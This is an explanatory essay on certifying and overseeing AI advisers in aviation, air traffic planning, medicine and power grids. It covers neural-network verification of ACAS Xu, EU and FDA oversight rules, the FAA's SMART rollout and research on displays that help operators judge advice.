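Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, argues that EASA gives only limited guidance on using assumptions about a whole system to define the domain of its AI component, meaning the conditions in which the component is expected to operate. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) worked through this problem for a collision-avoidance system compressed into neural networks. The domain guides the choice of training data, the tests and the monitoring in service, so if it omits a relevant condition,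 all three can miss it.

In service, the system must detect when its inputs leave the domain. EASA wants it to check both the range of the inputs and their distribution. A range check compares each input only with its own minimum and maximum, so it can miss a combination of values that never occurred in training if each value is within its limits.

Suppose that heat load and coolant flow in a plant normally rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two readings, each expressed as a number of standard deviations from its average. A common measure of how unusual the pair is, the Mahalanobis distance d, is given by:

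d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

If the load and flow readings are both two standard deviations above average, d is about 2, which is not unusual. If the load is two above and the flow is two below, d is about 9. A range check treats these cases alike, but only the first resembles the adviser's training data. In the second, a valve may have stuck or a sensor may have failed.

EASA also asks for a measure of the model's confidence in each output, and for records that let engineers notice inputs drifting slowly over months. None of these checks establishes that a particular recommendation is right. A model can still give bad advice when the input is familiar or its measured confidence is high.

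Outside the domain, the operator may also lose the adviser just when help would matter most. In the January 2025 collision over Washington, for example, the aircraft were too low for TCAS II to issue resolution advisories.

### Where the European rules stand

The Concept Paper is guidance that developers can use to prepare for approval. EASA published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. On the proposal's web page, EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

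The first proposal is a general framework, and a second will fit it to the rules of each branch of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA intended to issue the second in 2026. According to AVweb, it had not yet been issued in September.

Issue 03 of the Concept Paper is also a proposal. EASA (2026) released it on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and symbolic AI (systems that work from explicit rules and logic).

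NPA 2025-07 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, according to AVweb. Developers are already building cockpit advisers. One adviser, FOR-DEC AI, helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, and its developer stresses that the pilot still decides.

### How ACAS X computes its advice

Collision avoidance provides the best test of whether anyone can certify such an adviser. ACAS X is the family of systems that includes ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS II. Its designers described the problem mathematically and had a computer work out the best advice for each situation in advance, rather than writing the advisory rules by hand. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the method.

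The designers treat an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, with some randomness. For vertical advice, the state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the current advisory. The actions are the possible advisories, including none. The designers assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and much smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert.

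The expected cost Q of taking action a in state s is:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s' | s, a) × min Q(s', a')

C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that state s' comes next, and the minimum is the cost of the best action a' in that state. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards.

A small example shows how this balances collisions against nuisance alerts. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.05 for each step of advice. Two aircraft collide if they are at the same height when they pass. At each step without advice, one aircraft rises 100 feet relative to the other with probability ¼, falls 100 feet with probability ¼, and otherwise stays at the same relative height. At each step with advice, the height gap grows by 100 feet with probability ¾ and otherwise stays the same.

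| Steps left | Gap (feet) | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of advising | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | Advise |
| 1 | 100 | 0.250 | 0.050 | Advise |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0.050 | Wait |
| 2 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.163 | Advise |
| 2 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.063 | Advise |
| 2 | 200 | 0.013 | 0.050 | Wait |

With two steps left and a gap of 100 feet, for example, waiting has an expected cost of ¼ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.05 + ¼ × 0 = 0.10. With three steps left, waiting is better even at zero gap (0.11 against 0.14), because the aircraft may drift apart and there is still time to act if they don't. If the designers double the cost of advice, waiting also becomes the better choice at zero gap with two steps left. The policy is therefore optimal only for the costs and probabilities that people chose.

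The real calculation covers a fine grid of states and stores the results in a lookup table. In flight, the system estimates the current state, looks up the penalty for each advisory and selects the advisory with the lowest. Because the sensors are imprecise, it weighs several possible states by likelihood, and it interpolates between grid points. The table is huge but fixed, and engineers can inspect every entry.

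### From a table to neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can recommend turns. The early prototype that researchers studied chooses among five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its table of costs took up more than two gigabytes, which is too large for many of the certified computers in aircraft. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to reproduce those costs. Later work replaced this network with 45 smaller ones that together needed less than three megabytes.

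Each small network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores each of the five options, and the system recommends the one with the lowest score.

Compression saves memory but introduces errors. Where two options have nearly equal scores, a small error can change the recommendation. Testing the networks at every point in the table could still miss unexpected behavior between those points. Simulated encounters also cover only a finite number of cases. Researchers therefore looked for a way to prove how a network behaves for every input in a region.

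### Proving a property of a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that can check a drone's collision-avoidance adviser. A typical property is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, which would make it the recommended advice, when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft moving fast. The verifier searches this region for an input that breaks the property. Any such input gives engineers a concrete example of bad advice, and showing that none exists proves the property.

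The network is hard to verify because of its basic unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs 0 when its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. Once the verifier fixes which case applies to each unit, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these units, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases.

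Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 2, and the output y = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x). The task is to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. Each unit can reach 2, so a rough bound for y is 4, which proves nothing. Splitting the units into cases gives the answer:

- If x is below 0, then y = 1 − x, which is at most 2.
- If x is between 0 and 1, then y = 1.
- If x is above 1, then y = x, which is at most 2.

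The fourth combination, with both units at zero, is impossible because x cannot be both below 0 and above 1. The property therefore holds. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems. It first finds values that satisfy the linear equations, then repairs the units whose outputs do not match their inputs. To save work, it splits a unit into cases only when repeated repairs fail.

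Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved the head-on property for all 42 networks they checked it on, in a total of just under eight hours. It took about 50 hours to prove that one network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, and another check ran out of time. The verifier also found violations, including one after about 11 hours in a network that should have either advised "clear of conflict" or continued to advise a weak left turn. The method went well beyond testing, but it was slow, and the networks were tiny by the standards of modern AI.

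Verification has since become much faster. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, still includes 186 ACAS Xu queries and allows about two minutes for each. Leading tools now settle all of them. Alpha-beta-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It calculates linear bounds on each layer's output, which are much tighter than the rough bound in the example, and splits units only when these bounds don't settle the query. It also uses graphics processors to work on many cases at once.

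Other queries in the competition involve image networks far larger than those of ACAS Xu, but the properties proved about them are narrower. A property of a network with five inputs can cover a recognisable family of encounters, while one for a network with thousands of pixels as input usually covers only small changes to a single picture. For example, a proof that slight noise does not change the answer for one runway photograph does not show how the network will behave with a different runway. EASA made the same point in 2024, calling formal methods promising but limited to local evaluations.

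Verifiers can also be wrong. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks to contain hidden violations and used them to expose bugs in established tools. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a network violate a property that a verifier has reported as proved. This is a good reason for EASA's requirement that developers retest the model on the hardware that will run it.

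### From one recommendation to a whole encounter

A proof about a network's output does not guarantee that aircraft will avoid each other. A network that never recommends "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dead ahead could still alternate between recommending weak left and weak right turns. The turns would largely cancel out, and the drone would keep flying towards the intruder. Each recommendation also changes the next state and determines which of the 45 networks the system consults next.

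Closed-loop verification follows the adviser and the aircraft together through an encounter. Bak and Tran (2022) used this method in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* and found that the early ACAS Xu networks were unsafe. They divided the possible states into small cells, started from those in which the aircraft collide, and worked backwards one step at a time to find the cells from which the networks' advice could lead to a collision. The system would be safe if no such path reached back to the start of an encounter.

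Bak and Tran did find paths to a collision. Some arose only because the cells were too coarse, so they made the cells smaller until they found encounters in which the original networks also produced a collision. They had favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flew straight, so late pilots or faulty transponders could not explain the failures. The networks were research prototypes, and the industry standard for ACAS Xu uses tables, but researchers had spent years proving properties of these same networks.

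Closed-loop proofs can also succeed. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) studied simpler networks modelled on ACAS X. They used verifiers, including Reluplex, to bound the networks' outputs and calculated every way an encounter could unfold. They proved the systems safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within assumed bounds. When they loosened these bounds, potentially unsafe encounters appeared. One remedy was to lower the penalty for alerts and retrain the network so that it would warn earlier, though this also meant more nuisance alerts.

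The original table needs the same scrutiny. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) proved which advisories are safe under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. They found cases in which the advice of a development version of ACAS X conflicted with their theorem. An optimal policy can accept a small risk of collision to avoid many alerts, and its grid only approximates continuous flight.

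Some engineers combine certification with an independent safeguard. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed using the networks for most states and keeping part of the original table for the states where they could not show that the networks' advice was acceptable. This gives up some of the memory saving, but the developer no longer has to prove the networks correct in every state.

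People are harder to include in such a proof. Julian and Kochenderfer's method can allow for a delay before the pilot responds, but someone must set the maximum delay. A proof that allows five seconds does not cover a pilot who takes eight, turns the wrong way or decides the advice is mistaken. An adviser's certificate, unlike an automatic controller's, therefore depends on an assumption about the operator that no analysis of the network can verify.

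## The case for leaving the decision to a responsible person

Certifiers can only make assumptions about the operator, but many regulators, unions and operating organisations rely on that person for safety. They consider AI advice acceptable because a qualified person weighs it, decides what to do and answers for the result. They can tolerate mistakes from the AI, as they would from a junior colleague, provided the person in charge can tell good advice from bad.

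### What the operator contributes

The person responsible for a decision often knows things that are missing from the adviser's data. A plant operator may know that a contractor is working beside the pump the adviser wants to start. A doctor may have just heard that a patient stopped taking a drug that is still listed in the records. In both cases the adviser can reason correctly from its data and still give dangerous advice, and a safety monitor that reads the same data would approve it.

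People can also deal with situations that nobody foresaw. In July 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the crew could no longer move the control surfaces. The manufacturer had thought this so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. With help from an instructor pilot travelling as a passenger, the crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. An AI adviser trained on ordinary flights would have been far outside the conditions it was designed for. But famous rescues are poor evidence of how often people succeed, and operators also cause accidents by departing from sound procedures.

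US nuclear rules allow this kind of judgement. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its technical specifications to protect the public if no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure.

That operator holds a personal licence, which the NRC can suspend or revoke. Pilots and doctors can lose theirs too. The risk of losing a licence gives them a reason to question doubtful advice, and it means that someone has to explain the decision after an accident. An AI adviser has no licence to lose, and its developer may be far away and know little about the case.

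### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned this view into legal duties. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must enable the people in charge, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations
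- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital or grid company therefore cannot comply just by naming an overseer.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to postpone them as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law. Article 14 does not bind aircraft systems directly, but the EU must take its requirements into account when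 it writes aviation rules.

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. A developer can provide a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, but the operator may still accept every recommendation. Knowing about a bias does not remove it, and experiments are needed to measure how often operators catch bad advice.

### The FDA's independent-review test

In American law, whether decision-support software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can judge its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information about patients or with other medical knowledge, such as clinical guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional. That professional must be able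 to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the test in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it last revised in January 2026. Developers should describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how its algorithm works and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show the facts about the patient that led to the recommendation, and point out missing or unusual data. For example, a program might recommend a lower dose of a drug and show the kidney test result and the published guideline behind that advice. A program that showed only the dose would fail the FDA's test because a doctor could not check its reasoning.

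Software for urgent decisions also remains a medical device, because the clinician has too little time to review anything. This includes an alarm for a life-threatening condition, however well the developer explains it.

Under the 2022 version of the guidance, exempt software was supposed to offer the clinician a choice, and software that gave a single specific recommendation counted as a device. In the January revision, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, the exemption used to end at level 3, and in practice it now covers some advice at level 4.

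The FDA does not check the accuracy of recommendations from software that passes the test, so the clinician's review takes the place of the regulator's. But software can pass if a clinician could review its reasoning, even though a busy clinician might not. The test also suits some software better than others. A program that follows a published guideline can show which rule it applied, while the developers of a large neural network may be unable to explain a particular output.

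### SMART, an adviser for air traffic planners

The FAA now relies on human decision-makers in this way across all US airspace. Its new advisory system is called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced in June that the company Air Space Intelligence would build SMART and a new data system for the national command centre under a 12-year, $875 million contract.

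SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. It predicts where traffic will exceed capacity, then recommends changes to routes and departure times. If a storm is likely to halve the number of aircraft that can cross part of Virginia at 5 pm, SMART might recommend that some flights leave later and others fly around the area. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that staff can consider such changes hours or days in advance, and that the FAA hopes eventually to plan weeks or months ahead.

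In *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, Pope (2026) reports that specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities that handle the affected airspace, and local managers decide whether to act on them.

The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a "planning layer" that leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The safety limit is the minimum distance between aircraft, typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruising altitudes. SMART can change how many aircraft arrive in a controller's airspace and when, but the controller still keeps them separated, and TCAS II remains as a last resort. Travel Tomorrow reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy answered "hell no"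 when asked whether AI would replace controllers and manage the airspace.

This arrangement limits the harm that one bad recommendation can do, but planning errors can still affect safety. If SMART underestimates the traffic through an area, the controller there could face more aircraft than one person can comfortably handle, and by then there would be no recommendation left to refuse.

### From three airports to the whole country in 50 days

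The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026, for flights at the three main airports around Washington. On 10 November it announced SMART's expansion to all 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. By then, the FAA said, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, and on average each had saved 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

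That is fewer than four flights a day. The total saving is about 30 hours of flying time and 14,000 gallons of fuel. These figures suggest that SMART can find useful shortcuts, but the sample is small and measures efficiency rather than safety. Evidence about safety would include how often the forecasts were wrong, how many recommendations managers refused, and whether any area became busier than planned.

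Airlines for America, which represents the major US carriers, praised SMART as one of the FAA's boldest projects in decades. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the union for the controllers who handle the traffic resulting from SMART's advice, neither endorsed nor opposed it. In a statement reported in NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the union said it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, and so could not judge its effect on controllers. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told NPR that SMART would be "another tool in the toolbox", but he did not expect it to fix the larger problem, a shortage of thousands of controllers that forces many to work overtime.

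More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on 9 October to pause SMART. In their letter, published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. Several sources had also told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national rollout. The FAA expanded the system after 50 days and did not answer their questions about testing and training in its announcement.

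On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again, asking for a reply by 30 November. According to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, they still had no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated SMART, and they raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who questioned the pace. Their letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause of the telecommunications failure behind the ground stop, because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

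The critics have shown a lack of public evidence, but they have not shown that SMART is unsafe. The FAA may have done tests that it has not published. However, when an organisation justifies using an AI adviser by saying that people review its advice, outsiders need to know whether those people can review it properly.

### What a reviewer needs

A person needs enough time to check a recommendation. Google's cooling system makes a decision every five minutes, so an operator who needed five minutes to check each one would have no time for anything else. SMART has an advantage because it is used for planning, and a manager with hours to spare can telephone an airline or wait for the next forecast, whereas a pilot who receives a resolution advisory has only seconds to respond.

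An operator can catch more of an adviser's errors with information that doesn't come from the adviser. If the adviser is wrong once in 100 recommendations and the operator catches nine errors out of ten by checking separate evidence, only one bad recommendation in 1,000 gets through. If the operator sees only the adviser's display, and the errors come from bad data on that display, the rate stays close to one in 100.

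This may become a problem for SMART. Controllers have had to gather data from many screens and spreadsheets, and the FAA presents a single shared picture as one of the system's main benefits. But if staff stop consulting the separate sources, an error in the shared picture could mislead the specialists in Washington, the command centre and the local managers alike, and their three reviews would then offer little more protection than one.

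The reviewer has to know both the job and the AI system's weaknesses, and must recognise sound advice as well as errors. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an operator who catches nine of the errors but wrongly refuses 2 percent of the sound recommendations will turn down about 20 good ones. The review then helps only if the nine errors would have done more harm than the 20 wrong refusals.

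Staff who first heard of SMART a few days before its launch had little chance to learn when its forecasts tend to fail. In their letter, the lawmakers asked what training staff had received and how the system performs in severe weather or with degraded data. They also cited a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact", which means agencies must test it before use, obtain an independent review of its likely effects and train its operators. The lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation had put SMART in this category. The answer may depend on whether a planning layer counts as part of a traffic control system.

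**Authority to refuse without penalty.** A right to refuse means little if using it damages a person's career. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length an algorithm had predicted. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was only a guide and did not decide coverage, but the target gave staff a strong reason to treat the algorithm's prediction as the decision.

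Operators can also face milder pressure to accept advice. If they must justify every refusal in writing but can accept with one click, they will tend to accept when tired. The reports about SMART concern staff who questioned the speed of the rollout, not staff who refused its advice, but people who see colleagues punished for questioning a rollout may also hesitate to refuse the system's advice.

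It is also unclear who can refuse a recommendation. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, quotes a New York Times report that controllers can heed or ignore the recommendations, while in Pope's account, local managers make that choice. This matters because a manager might accept a plan that leaves a controller with too much traffic. The lawmakers asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after their managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records such overrides. Without those records, the FAA could not tell whether people were reviewing recommendations carefully or approving them routinely.

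### Does oversight legitimise bad tools?

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that a person be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume, without support from research, that people can reliably spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.

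If that assumption is false, the rule can do more harm than good. An agency that would never let a flawed algorithm decide by itself may adopt it once a person has to approve each result. The approval reassures the public while the flaws remain. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who signed, although that employee did not choose the tool and may have had no means of checking it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. This weakens the argument from accountability, because punishing someone for an error they could not have detected does not make the next decision safer.

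Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review that case and approve or reject it. If the FAA had followed this procedure with SMART, it would have had to answer most of the lawmakers' questions before 21 September. It might, for example, have given managers a mix of good and deliberately faulty recommendations and measured how many of each they accepted.

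Supporters of human oversight reply that Green's evidence is a reason to improve the conditions in which people review advice. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that to be effective, an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, enough access to the relevant facts, enough self-control and the right intentions for the role. An organisation can improve each of these through staffing, displays, training and protection for people who refuse. Removing the person would not fix a flawed algorithm, and it would lose whatever that person knows that the sensors miss.

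Green also accepts oversight that an agency has shown to work, so the two positions differ mainly over what should happen before that evidence exists. A supporter of oversight may let an agency introduce the adviser and improve the reviewers' conditions as problems emerge, while Green would keep the adviser out of use until then. Green's rule makes more sense where a mistake can kill people before anyone has learned from it. The reply to Green is most convincing for planning tools such as SMART, where managers have time to check and controllers still separate the aircraft. It is weakest for urgent advice, because neither training nor a better display can give a pilot time to investigate a resolution advisory.

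## The case for showing limits and options instead of one answer

Human oversight usually means that an operator receives one recommendation and accepts or refuses it. Cognitive engineers, who study how people control complex machinery, think this arrangement makes mistakes more likely. To judge a recommendation, the operator has to work out the alternatives and the downsides of each, which is most of the work the system was supposed to save. Under time pressure, many operators will skip that work and follow or ignore the recommendation without evaluating it. Cognitive engineers propose showing operators which actions the safety limits permit and the downsides of each, then letting them choose.

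TCAS II already does a little of this, because the green and red arcs on its vertical-speed dial show the pilot the limits as well as the instruction. Pilots can read the dial in a few seconds because it shows only one quantity, but most operators have to weigh several at once.

### Drawing the safe region

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design around 1990, mainly for process plants. These displays show the limits that physics and safety rules place on the system, so the operator can see what is possible even in a situation that no procedure covers.

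Researchers at Delft University of Technology have built such a display for air traffic controllers, called the solution space diagram. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, describe a version that appears as a ring around the selected aircraft. Each point in the diagram stands for a velocity. Its direction from the centre gives the heading, and its distance gives the speed. Coloured zones mark velocities that would bring the aircraft too close to another.

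The zones follow from simple geometry. Suppose that two aircraft are a distance d apart and must stay at least R apart. Subtract the second aircraft's velocity from the first's to get the relative velocity. If both fly straight, they will come too close whenever the relative velocity points within an angle α of the line between them, where:

sin α = R ÷ d

These relative velocities form a cone. Adding the second aircraft's velocity to each of them gives the zone of forbidden velocities for the first aircraft. The zone looks like a triangle because the diagram cuts it off at the first aircraft's highest speed.

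For example, an aircraft is flying north at 480 knots. A second is 20 nautical miles further north and 20 miles further east, flying west at the same speed, so they are on course to collide in two and a half minutes. They are 28.3 miles apart and must stay at least 5 miles apart, which makes α about 10 degrees. If the first aircraft keeps its speed, it must turn by more than about 20 degrees, either right to pass behind the other aircraft or left to pass in front. If it keeps its heading, it must slow to below 334 knots or speed up to more than 690, and an airliner at cruising altitude can do neither. The controller can see all this at a glance because the triangle covers the whole range of speeds the aircraft can fly on its present heading.

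Each additional aircraft adds a triangle, and the area outside the triangles is the solution space. The calculation involves no machine learning, so it is far easier for engineers to verify than an AI adviser. But it assumes that the other aircraft will hold their course, and an error in an aircraft's reported position puts that aircraft's triangle in the wrong place.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

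The European research project MUFASA tested how controllers respond when a machine suggests one solution on such a display. In *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, Borst, Westin and Hilburn (2012) set out to vary the level of automation, traffic complexity, and how well the machine's strategy matched the controller's.

The researchers recorded sixteen controllers resolving conflicts by hand. They later disguised the scenarios and presented each controller's own solutions as advice from the machine, so that the advice would perfectly match that controller's style. Controllers accepted this advice more often than advice that did not match their style, and responded to it faster. But they still rejected 61 of the 256 replays (23.8 percent), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

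This looks like prejudice against machines, but controllers may also solve the same conflict differently on different days. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested both explanations in 2015 with fourteen Swedish controllers. In the first week, each controller solved the same conflict between two aircraft crossing at right angles four times, hidden among other scenarios. Two weeks later, the controllers faced it again with an aid that suggested either their own usual solution or a colleague's. The researchers told them that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way.

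Ten of the fourteen controllers had solved the conflict the same way all four times, and the other four had done so three times out of four. This result depends on what counts as "the same way", because some controllers always turned the same aircraft, while others always steered whichever aircraft they had picked behind the other one. Westin and colleagues concluded that ordinary variation could explain the rejections in the first study. The first study may also have defined a controller's style wrongly, so that some of its "matching" advice did not match.

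To test for prejudice, the researchers told five experienced controllers that the advice came from a colleague in some runs and from automation in others. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so there were too few refusals to compare. In questionnaires, they rated the "human" solutions as somewhat safer, although the solutions were identical. Two also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

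Between them, the two studies showed both behaviours that cognitive engineers warn about. But there are many good ways to separate two aircraft, so a controller who rejects one safe solution may pick another that is just as good. The controllers in the first study also saw the advice on a solution space diagram, which may have helped them find an alternative they preferred.

### Does the display help?

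The remaining nine controllers in the 2015 study, all trainees, compared two versions of the diagram. One showed the forbidden headings only at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed the full triangles. The trainees accepted 26 of 36 suggestions, with no difference between the versions. They found the second version more cluttered, but said the triangles made the reasons for a suggestion much easier to understand.

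A larger trial also found that more information did not make advice more acceptable. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and got usable data from 32. Their AI adviser recommended a new heading in one of three formats: a line on the radar screen, the line with a solution space diagram, or both with a written explanation. The format had no significant overall effect, and controllers tended to respond less favorably to the fuller formats.

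The researchers think the extra detail showed controllers how much distance the advice was meant to leave between the aircraft, so those who preferred a different distance could adjust the heading. They argue that designers should aim for understanding, and that better understanding may well reduce agreement. This is the right way to read the result for safety, because a display that made controllers more likely to accept every recommendation would also make them more likely to accept bad ones.

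A more useful test is whether controllers notice faulty advice. Borst and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC*, using advice based on unreliable position data. They added explicit links between the radar picture and the solution space diagram, so that controllers could trace a forbidden zone back to the aircraft that caused it. In complex traffic, the links significantly improved controllers' ability to detect and diagnose the faults.

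Showing operators the limits may also help them keep their skills, since they still have to find the solution themselves. In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices*, Borst, Visser and colleagues report fears in aviation that more intelligent support will erode controllers' expertise, and explore ecological displays as a training tool.

### Evidence for and against each option

Some decisions can't be shown in a simple picture like the solution space diagram. For these, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI" in 2023. The system gives evidence for and against each option the person is considering, instead of recommending one and explaining it. A doctor who suspects either pneumonia or heart failure would see which test results support each diagnosis and which count against it. The doctor has to compare the two because the system gives no answer to accept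 without thinking. But the comparison takes time, and a doctor who already favours one diagnosis may read only the evidence that supports it.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reports that TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, already uses this idea. It describes TenneT's GridOptions tool as the first AI-based decision support in the control room of a transmission grid. The tool deals with congestion, which occurs when forecast power flows exceed what some lines can carry. Operators can often relieve a line by opening or closing busbar couplers, the switches that join sections of a substation, so that power takes another route. This costs far less than paying power stations to change their output.

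A power grid has too many combinations of switches for a person to examine. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues explain in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that grid engineers usually rely on experience to find a remedy and then test it in a simulator. The remedy must also pass the N-1 test, which requires that no line be overloaded if any single piece of equipment fails.

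Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how the first version builds plans for the next day. It covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid, with nine substations that operators can reconfigure:

1. A fast, simplified calculation estimates the load on every line, for each hour and each permitted configuration, with all equipment working and with each single failure. Configurations with more than three open couplers are out, as are those in which one failure would cut off part of the grid.
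2. The software keeps configurations that stay within the limits, and favours those that do so for many hours in a row.
3. It joins these configurations into plans for the whole day. The cost of a plan is a weighted sum of objectives such as low line loads, few switching times and few open couplers. The software tries many random sets of weights and finds the cheapest plans for each set.
4. It groups the plans by the substations they change, and keeps a few from each group. This leaves 20 to 30 plans that differ in kind as well as in cost.
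5. The simulator that the control room already uses checks these plans with a full calculation.

The fifth step resembles an independent monitor, except that operators see the test results instead of a filtered list. A table shows the highest line load in each plan for every hour, along with the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Values above the warning thresholds are marked in yellow and red. The table includes the default plan of leaving every coupler closed, and the operator can open any plan to see the effect of each possible failure.

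### What GridOptions has shown

Viebahn and colleagues found that simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. In one example, changing two substations in the morning removed every overload but one. The plans were also significantly better than the ones operators often consider. However, Viebahn and colleagues do not report whether the tool improved operators' decisions.

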